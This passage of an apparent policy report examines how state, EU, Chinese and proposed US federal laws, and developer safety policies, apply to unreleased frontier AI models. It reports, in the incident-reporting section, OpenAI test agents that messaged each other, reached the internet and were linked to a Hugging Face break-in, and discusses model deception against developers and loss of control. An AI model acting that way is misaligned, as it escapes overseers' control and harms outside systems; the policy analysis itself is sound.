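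- **Registration.** No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.
- **Rules.** The office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could give "extensively" a meaning without waiting for a court.
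- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- **Territory.** The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

The territorial limit matters more for internal models than for public ones, because a released chatbot has users in New York almost immediately, while an unreleased model may have no connection with the state. The hypothetical company could probably avoid the law by training and running its model in California and denying any New York staff access to it.

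The registration duty is the closest these laws come to a licence, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement. But the office has no stated power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The duty covers developing, deploying and operating, so a company that trained a model elsewhere and only stores it in New York would seem to fall outside it.

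### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, including risks from storage. The engrossed text also carried over the clauses on "extensively" and on protecting unreleased weights. The summary of the final bill in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the framework's topics.

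The main new requirement in Illinois's law is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that disclosure statements and the ban on false statements take effect in January 2027, while the framework, audit and incident reporting requirements don't take effect until January 2028.

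Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework, and notes that OpenAI used similar words when it endorsed the Illinois bill. That description seems right for released models, because a company can hardly keep a popular product out of three large states. It is too strong for unreleased models, because which laws apply to them depends on where the company works. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

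### Which incidents a developer must report

Both California and New York require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", including one that involves an unreleased model, and both ask whether the incident was connected with internal use. The two laws define such an incident in nearly the same words. It can be:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury;
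- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition leaves out the main danger in version A. If a foreign intelligence service copied the invented company's weights from storage, the company would not have to report the theft under the weights clause until somebody was hurt. By then the thief might have had the model for months. New York's first version would have covered the theft itself, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It also listed the escape of weights, unauthorised use of a model and the critical failure of technical controls.

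Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious known incident with an unreleased model, was reportable in California. Nobody was injured and the known damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the clause on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company or only did things it had not allowed. The exception for tests that elicit deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure attacks on software.

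The reporting deadline would also have depended on the state. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. The second starting point matters when a company receives warnings and does not act on them. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had given staff enough facts, the 72 hours would have started then, more than three weeks before the company connected its test with the break-in. In both states, developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

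### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model together with whatever people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. The most relevant duties here fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The computing threshold for these duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, so the invented company's model is well above it.

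Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model or a system on the market, or that put a system into service. Whether this covers a model kept for internal use depends on several provisions, read in sequence.

"Placing on the market" means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that keeps a model to itself does not seem to meet this definition. "Putting into service" is wider and includes supplying an AI system "for own use" in the EU (Article 3(11)), so a developer that gives its European staff a new coding assistant has arguably put a system into service. But this definition covers only systems, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

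Under Recital 97, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. However, the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

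Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The fullest argument for applying the EU AI Act to unreleased models is Matteo Pistillo's memorandum, summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). He finds four ways the Act might apply. A developer may put a system into service for its own use in the EU, or place it on the EU market by using it in its own business there. Its European staff may count as "deployers", the Act's term for those who use a system. The Act may also apply if staff in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad.

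Pistillo reads the research exclusions narrowly. In his view, Article 2(8) covers only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, so the exclusion ends when staff start to use the model for work. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the only purpose of both developing and using the model. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo also borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, where scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. On this reading, a small model that a company builds only to study how deception arises is exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial product isn't.

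For general-purpose models, he relies on Recital 97. A model that does serious internal work needs tools, permissions and connections to other software, and so becomes part of a system. He argues that once the company puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

Apollo Research itself calls the question open and sets out the main objection to coverage. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act mentions putting *systems* into service but only placing *models* on the market. Legislators could have written "putting into service" for models too if they had wanted internal use to trigger the duties for models. Coverage would then depend on Recital 97, but EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to extend them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer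 could argue that a model used only by its research staff never leaves that stage.

The research exclusion might also be wider than Pistillo thinks. Apollo Research acknowledges that the European Commission could treat very large-scale AI research as scientific, by analogy with the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Companies that describe their internal models as research tools would welcome that reading.

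Pistillo seems to have the stronger argument on the research exclusions, because the word "sole" in Article 2(6) is hard to reconcile with a model that speeds up work on commercial products. His argument from Recital 97 is weaker, because anyone who uses the recital to bring internal models into the Act must also accept its exception for purely internal processes. The question is then whether the internal work is essential for a product or service. A company whose model writes most of its code, as Claude does at Anthropic, would struggle to argue that the model is inessential. A laboratory that sells nothing, or that uses a model only for side projects, would have a much better claim to the exception.

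The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this middle position. They treat a model as placed on the market when its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission enforces these duties, so a developer would be unwise to ignore its view.

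Kwon and Casper also conclude that most general-purpose models in operational internal use would fall under the Act. They cite Pistillo's memorandum for the main steps of the argument, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Whether the Act applies to the invented company depends first on where its employees work and where the model's output is used. If all 500 employees work in California and nothing the model produces is used in Europe, the Act probably does not apply on any reading. If 50 of them work in Paris, the argument above becomes relevant.

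### The Code of Practice and its model reports

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and explains how providers can meet the Act's duties for models. Kwon and Casper note that its scope is no wider than the Act's. For models within that scope, however, providers who follow the Code must do more than the American laws require.

Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. Certain changes trigger new evaluations, such as changes in the computing power a company uses to train or run the model, or in the tools the model can use. This suits internal models, which often gain new tools without a formal release. Incident reporting also covers the whole lifecycle and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the company never releases the model. The theft of stored weights would probably count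 as a reportable incident even without any injury, which is an advantage over the American definitions.

The Code is much weaker on information about particular models. When a provider places a model on the market, it must give a detailed Model Report with evaluation results and a description of capabilities. Kwon and Casper write that when a model is used only internally, regulators mainly see the provider's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level account of its procedures. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company might treat its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

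This account is in some tension with the case for coverage. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. Requiring the report only on release therefore makes it harder to argue that the company had already placed the model on the market. A regulator who wanted to know about internal models could use Pistillo's reading to ask for the full report, and a company could resist by pointing to the ordinary meaning of "market".

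### China's exemption

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or apply generative AI without offering such a service. Because it includes the word "apply", the exemption covers everyday use inside a company as well as experiments. Versions A, B and C would all be exempt. Legislators have since added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but it places no specific duty on a company that holds an unreleased model.

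### The test case under each law

In the table, the invented company has some staff or computers in New York, Illinois and the EU. If it had none in those places, it would have to comply only with California's law.

| Law | Version A: weights in storage | Version B: internal testing | Version C: research by 500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The framework must cover the model and the security of its weights | As in A, plus summaries to the state if testing counts as internal use | As in A, plus summaries to the state and a review if the use is "extensive" |
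| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement if the company developed the model partly in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
| Illinois's SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | The framework, including weight security, and an annual audit | As in A, plus the risks of internal use if testing counts | As in A, plus the risks of internal use |
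| EU AI Act, Pistillo's reading | Outside the Act | Outside the Act while testing comes before any deployment | Covered, unless scientific research is the model's sole purpose |
| EU AI Act, opposing reading | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| China's 2023 measures | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The outcome under the state laws is clearest for Version C, because 500 employees doing research is "extensive" use on almost any definition. The company would have to review its safeguards and report to California, but it could keep using the model. Even if its own assessment found a high risk of mass harm, SB 53 would not require it to stop unless it had already promised to do so in its framework.

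Version B is the least certain case, because both the American laws and the EU Act treat testing mainly as something a responsible developer does before the regulated activity begins. That made more sense when a test consisted of questions and answers than it does when a test gives hundreds of agents tools and instructions to break into computers.

### One-time assessments of models that keep changing

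Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the EU rules, the two state laws of 2025 and a federal bill treat internal models. The scope of the laws is unclear, as the disputes over "extensively" and "own use" show. Regulators cannot easily find out which internal models exist. And the laws tend to assess a model at a fixed point in time, although an internal model may keep changing.

This last gap arises because the laws borrow from product safety, where a manufacturer finishes a product, an inspector checks it, and the manufacturer sells that version. A company that offers a model to customers has a reason to keep it stable, since sudden changes would disrupt the customers' software. It has less reason to keep an internal model stable. Engineers can train the model further on the company's own code, connect it to new tools, link it with other models, or make several variants that develop separately.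 Each step may look minor, and there may be no clear point at which an experiment becomes routine use.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February. By March its capabilities may be quite different. SB 53 requires the company to explain in its framework when a modified model needs new disclosures, but the company sets the criteria and may judge each change too small to count. The next quarterly summary should reflect the difference, though it need not include the underlying test data.

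Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in about four months. At that pace, a company could use a model to help build its successor before the state received a quarterly summary that mentioned it. The EU Code handles this better on paper because it ties new assessments to changes in computing power or tools, but there too the provider decides whether a change is material.

A law that required a new assessment after every change to a model could slow ordinary research, including research on safety, because any internal use of a model may also be part of developing it. Kwon and Casper accept this good argument against simply tightening the rules, and they present their options as trade-offs. They suggest, for example, that a new assessment could follow when a model shows a specified capability or when staff begin to use it for a specified kind of task. Most daily changes would then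 need no new assessment, but connecting a research model to the company's security systems would still trigger one.

### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

Early in the year, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and gave developers only a contact for their reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

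The most substantial review so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check their claims. The paper defends this approach because legislating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

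They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and name three things California still has to do. It needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, it must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last two apply directly to unreleased models, because the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may leave important events unreported to the state, and a company could automate its research without releasing anything.

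Ziosi and her co-authors know the subject closely, but the team has ties to the companies and the regulator. One co-author now works at Anthropic, another works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, though they did the work before they moved. The team writes chiefly about how to put the law into practice, and its general conclusions do not show whether the law has made any internal model safer.

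Official evidence will remain limited for some time. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. The law does not require it to publish anything about the summaries on internal use, so outsiders may not learn how many the state has received or whether anyone acted on them.

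## What have developers promised about models they withhold?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published policies on what to do if a model becomes dangerous before they have adequate safeguards. All four promised to withhold such a model from release, and most also promised to stop or delay development at some level of danger. Anthropic went further and promised in 2025 to delete weights it could not secure. In February 2026 it dropped that promise along with its general pledge to pause. It now commits to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors, and otherwise promises mainly to explain its decisions.

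### Anthropic's first rules for storing a model

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, around "AI Safety Levels". It modelled them on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level had one set of measures for storing the model's weights and another for using the model, whether inside or outside the company. The storage measures addressed the risks of "merely possessing a powerful AI model", such as theft.

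The invented company in the test case would have needed the storage measures in all three versions, and in versions B and C it would also have needed the measures for use. Anthropic explicitly counted safety testing as internal use, a question California's SB 53 leaves open. Models at the third level could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe or showed early signs of copying themselves. For these, Anthropic promised to keep records of all internal use for at least 30 days and to monitor them for misuse and for unexpected attempts by the model to act in the outside world.

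Anthropic also built in a safety margin. It would test models during training each time their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at one sixth of the level Anthropic considered dangerous, so a model that narrowly passed one test could reach at most four sixths of that level before the next.

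If a model still exceeded its safety limits, Anthropic said it would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would meet "to determine whether the level of danger merits deletion of the weights", so it did not promise to delete them. It made a firmer commitment to stop increasing its models' capabilities whenever it could not keep up with its own safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

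### The promise to delete

By version 2.2 of its policy, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic had committed to deleting model weights as a last resort. If a model needed the third level of security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company would first look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic wrote, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." It would also not train any model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely, because interim measures would usually be available.

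The protection this promise offered depended on what counted as secure. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insider threats. It did not cover states that targeted Anthropic specifically, and version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from its scope. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise even if a determined intelligence service could steal the weights.

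Anthropic left out these insiders because it thought the biological threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which tricks a model into answering what it should refuse, than through theft. The argument is reasonable for a public model but weaker for a withheld one. A withheld model has no public users to jailbreak it, so theft and misuse by insiders make up more of the remaining risk.

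### Can preservation and deletion conflict?

On 4 November 2025 (the date given in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*), Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides of retiring models, including losses for users who value them, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process.

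The two promises could conflict, and both were in force for sixteen weeks, until Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. A conflict would have arisen if staff had used a model heavily during that time and it turned out to need better security than even an isolated network could provide. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to delete the weights, and the November commitment would have required it to keep them. The commitment's published wording on internal models has no exception for a model that is too dangerous to store. No public record suggests that this happened.

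In version A of the test case, only the deletion promise would have applied, because nobody has used the model and so it would not qualify for preservation. Version B would qualify for preservation only if testing counts as "significant internal use", a phrase about as vague as "extensively" in the state laws. In version C, both promises would have applied.

In practice a company can usually avoid the conflict by keeping the files encrypted and offline, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face attack. But the storage has to stay secure for decades, while the tools for breaking into it improve. A deletion order would rule out storage altogether, and a company's voluntary promise to preserve a model is no defence against such an order, although Anthropic's promise suggests it would be reluctant to comply.

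### What the 2026 rewrite dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests on the argument that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive was blunter, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

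Anthropic therefore split its policy into what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The difference matters most for models that speed up AI research. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels and controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing an internal model. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research and keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It does not promise to reach the recommended standard.

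The deletion promise has gone. It does not appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, and the company's log of changes since February records no later removal, so it almost certainly went with the rewrite. A commitment to delay survives in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
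- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation is likely to arise soon. AFP reports in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Hürriyet Daily News) that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find. Proving that every serious competitor is careful would be even harder, because companies reveal little about their internal models.

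| Version | If Anthropic cannot secure the weights | Internal use | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Locks down a model that has passed the next level, and executives consider deletion | Keeps records and monitors them | Pauses until the storage measures are ready |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Tries interim measures, then deletes the weights | Limits access and monitors use | Trains nothing of equal or greater capability until security is adequate |
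| 3.4 (July 2026) | Has no specific consequence | Reports on models that pose significantly higher risks of certain kinds | Delays in the two situations above |

The current reporting duty has a gap that matters for the test case. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. This applies only if those risks concern automated research or misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. A withheld model whose only unusual danger was biological would not trigger the duty, and neither would a model in storage, since nobody has deployed it.

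The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He gives it credit for admitting the change in advance. In a second post under the same title, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is slightly too harsh, since the two delay clauses and the reporting deadlines are commitments, but he is right about the old pledge to pause. Anthropic's defence has some force, because keeping a promise that would leave the frontier to less careful companies might do more harm than openly withdrawing it. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it allowed for reckless competitors only in an extreme emergency.

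### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

The new policy was first seriously tested on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors, shortly before its shares began trading, that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. Eight days earlier, the company had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter that quotes the filings. Anthropic based the later decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

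The threshold is met if the pace of progress doubles and AI plausibly caused the doubling to a substantial degree. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, which makes a ninefold gain. Twice that pace would mean two years' progress in one, and because yearly gains multiply, the total would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic had changed the threshold twice that year, in April and July. The July change made it harder to meet by excluding cases where progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic still concluded that it had met the threshold.

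The old policy would have required specific safeguards at such a point, and a pause if they were missing. The new one requires no pause, but Anthropic must pursue its security research, the central logs and its tests of models' behaviour, and report on them. It must also have an outside expert review any risk report that covers a model over the threshold and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic does not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, to be over the threshold, although it calls that judgement uncertain. If no existing model is over it, the duty to seek outside review may not have started.

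METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on such a judgement. Anthropic said publicly that it thought AI and other factors had sped up progress by less than a factor of two, but the public version of the report didn't reveal how close the figure was. METR, which had access to the full report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97, Zinner reports. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

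### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards the Critical level requires.

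A company can comply with the High-level rule by keeping the model to itself, because the duty applies only to release. Withholding the model is not enough at the Critical level, where training and testing also need safeguards. Only the Critical-level rule could affect a model that OpenAI never intended to release, like the one behind most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

GPT-6 Astra made the Critical rule for cybersecurity relevant in August and September 2026. OpenAI then shelved the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but reportedly kept the base model for further training. Shelving the release protected customers and the public from one set of risks, but it did not settle whether the company could safely go on training the base model, which is what matters under a rule about development. The base model could also become the starting point for several later models, so withholding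 one version may do little to limit the capability the company holds. OpenAI has since adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, a spokesperson told Mills.

Google DeepMind's commitments were less definite from the start. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take additional measures such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This rule directly covers internal use, but only for one kind of danger. The company could still use a model internally without such a review if the model was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

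Meta dealt most directly with access to a withheld model. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 rates a model "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack without being uniquely necessary for it. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team, with protection against hacking and theft, while it tried to reduce the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack and the danger could not be reduced, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Both rules assume that the weights continue to exist. They would also rule out version C of the test case, because 500 employees are too many to be a core research team.

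### Which promises held, and who could check

Anthropic (2026) lists several of the company's own failures under the first policy, including a round of tests finished three days late and some that did too little to draw out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none had created more than minimal risk. The eleven months in which its contractors used models without the biological filters are harder to judge. Version 2.2 allowed trusted users to have a model with fewer safeguards, provided that vetting, access controls and monitoring gave equivalent protection. Whether the gap broke that rule depends on what other controls covered the contractors. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, which suggests that nobody had checked whether those controls gave equivalent protection.

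Anthropic has also kept promises, some of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's programme that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. But the system protects released models more than withheld ones, and Anthropic did its own grading of the result.

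For internal models, the clearest progress has been in disclosure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes the company's review before internal deployment and assesses the unreleased Model 2 alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Few companies would volunteer such a modest claim about their own precautions, but the people who made it also decide whether to continue. The chief executive and one other officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' being just as dangerous.

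Holding back has sometimes slowed the companies down. Training pauses followed the 2026 incidents, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In April, Anthropic added a reminder to its policy that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Such pauses are real restraint, but they are voluntary, so a company can end them whenever it chooses.

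The pressure to resume is strong. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. It warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders also wrote to investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, especially when AI is driving it. These warnings may make restraint easier to defend later, but the company still decides how much to exercise.

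California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes company policies of this kind as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But Anthropic keeps its legal compliance frameworks in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law. Misleading the public about it still might, because SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk.

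The White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls and auditors, addresses the problem of companies grading themselves. An auditor with enough access could have found the missing filters or the figure of 1.97, but could not hold a company to a promise it had withdrawn. An audit in 2025 could have checked whether Anthropic was ready to keep its promise to delete weights it could not secure, but by March 2026 the company had dropped that promise.

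Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the speed of research.

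## What new rules on unreleased models have been proposed?

The proposals range from fuller reporting to an international cap on training. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would affect unreleased models most directly. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a dangerous model, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Other proposals would forbid certain uses of such a model or control which models a company may train. Few of the proposals deal with existing models that nobody is running, and the bills in Congress would not require a company to delete one.

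### Duties based on what a model does

Kwon and Casper propose the mildest options, based on the principle that a company using a model internally should take the same precautions it already has to take with a comparable product. They offer legislators choices rather than a draft law, so their options have no fixed penalties.

A company's duties for an unreleased model could depend on how staff use it, such as whether they run it with reduced safeguards, or on the total computing power the company has spent running it.

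Rough figures show how much use would trigger duties based on a computing limit. A model needs roughly two operations per weight to produce one token, which is about three quarters of a word. A model that uses all of its trillion weights therefore needs about 2×10^12 operations per token. Suppose the duties began at 10^25 operations of use, or 5 trillion tokens. If 500 employees each used 100 million tokens a day, mostly through AI agents, the company would reach the limit in 100 days. A malicious employee who needed 10 million tokens of help with a biological weapon would use two millionths of the limit.

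Kwon and Casper suggest that a computing limit could also restrict how much a company can run a model before it meets the law's security requirements. This would give a thief or a malicious insider less opportunity in the meantime.

Other proposals would give regulators more information. A company could be required to record every change to a model, let inspectors see those records, and submit the data behind its risk assessments as well as the summaries that California now receives. It could also have to notify a higher authority immediately if tests produced certain results.

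For companies that break the rules, Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal model, or a ban on releasing products until internal use complies. A release ban would put heavy pressure on a company like Anthropic but none on a laboratory that sells nothing. All of these penalties depend on somebody finding the violation. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. California's protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and New York's law has none.

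### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not take part could not deploy their systems and would face fines starting at $1 million a day.

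The bill's ban on deployment does not cover internal use. The bill, as quoted by Kwon and Casper, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that keeps its model in-house therefore cannot break the ban, no matter how dangerous the model is or how heavily its own staff use it. This is odd for a bill about scheming and loss of control, since both can happen before a release.

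The duty to take part is wider, applying to anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a system that automates a company's own research. If so, the department could demand the weights of an unreleased model, but only if it knew the model existed, and the bill does not require developers to come forward. A company could run such a model for years in breach of its duty, and the department might find out only from a whistleblower or when the model was eventually released.

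None of the three versions of the test case would break the ban. The department's right to request the weights is clearest in version C, where the model does useful work. In version A, the company has stored the model and has no plans to use it, so it could argue that it had not developed the model for use in commerce.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) explicitly covers internal use. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the same day, with no further action recorded as of early September.

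The bill's duties grow with the size of the company:

- **Frontier developers**, defined much as in California's law, must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when they deploy a new model.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must register, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it, and report on the risks of internal use.
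- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also submit to continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

The hypothetical company is a large frontier developer if it has spent at least a billion dollars on AI over three years, which is likely for a company that trains models of this size. The revenue limit is much lower than California's $500 million a year, so fewer companies that keep their models for internal use would fall below it. However, a company with no revenue would never count as large, even if it had spent $20 billion.

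**Everyday duties.** Much of the bill resembles the state laws, but it is stricter in several ways that matter for unreleased models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which the states leave largely to the companies. Each framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally at all. The bill also omits the word "extensively", which causes many problems in the state laws.

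The definition of a critical safety incident is also broader. It includes unauthorised access to model weights or their theft, even if nobody is hurt, and any loss of control of a model. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. It would probably have to report a theft from storage in version A within days, while under California's law it might never have to. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

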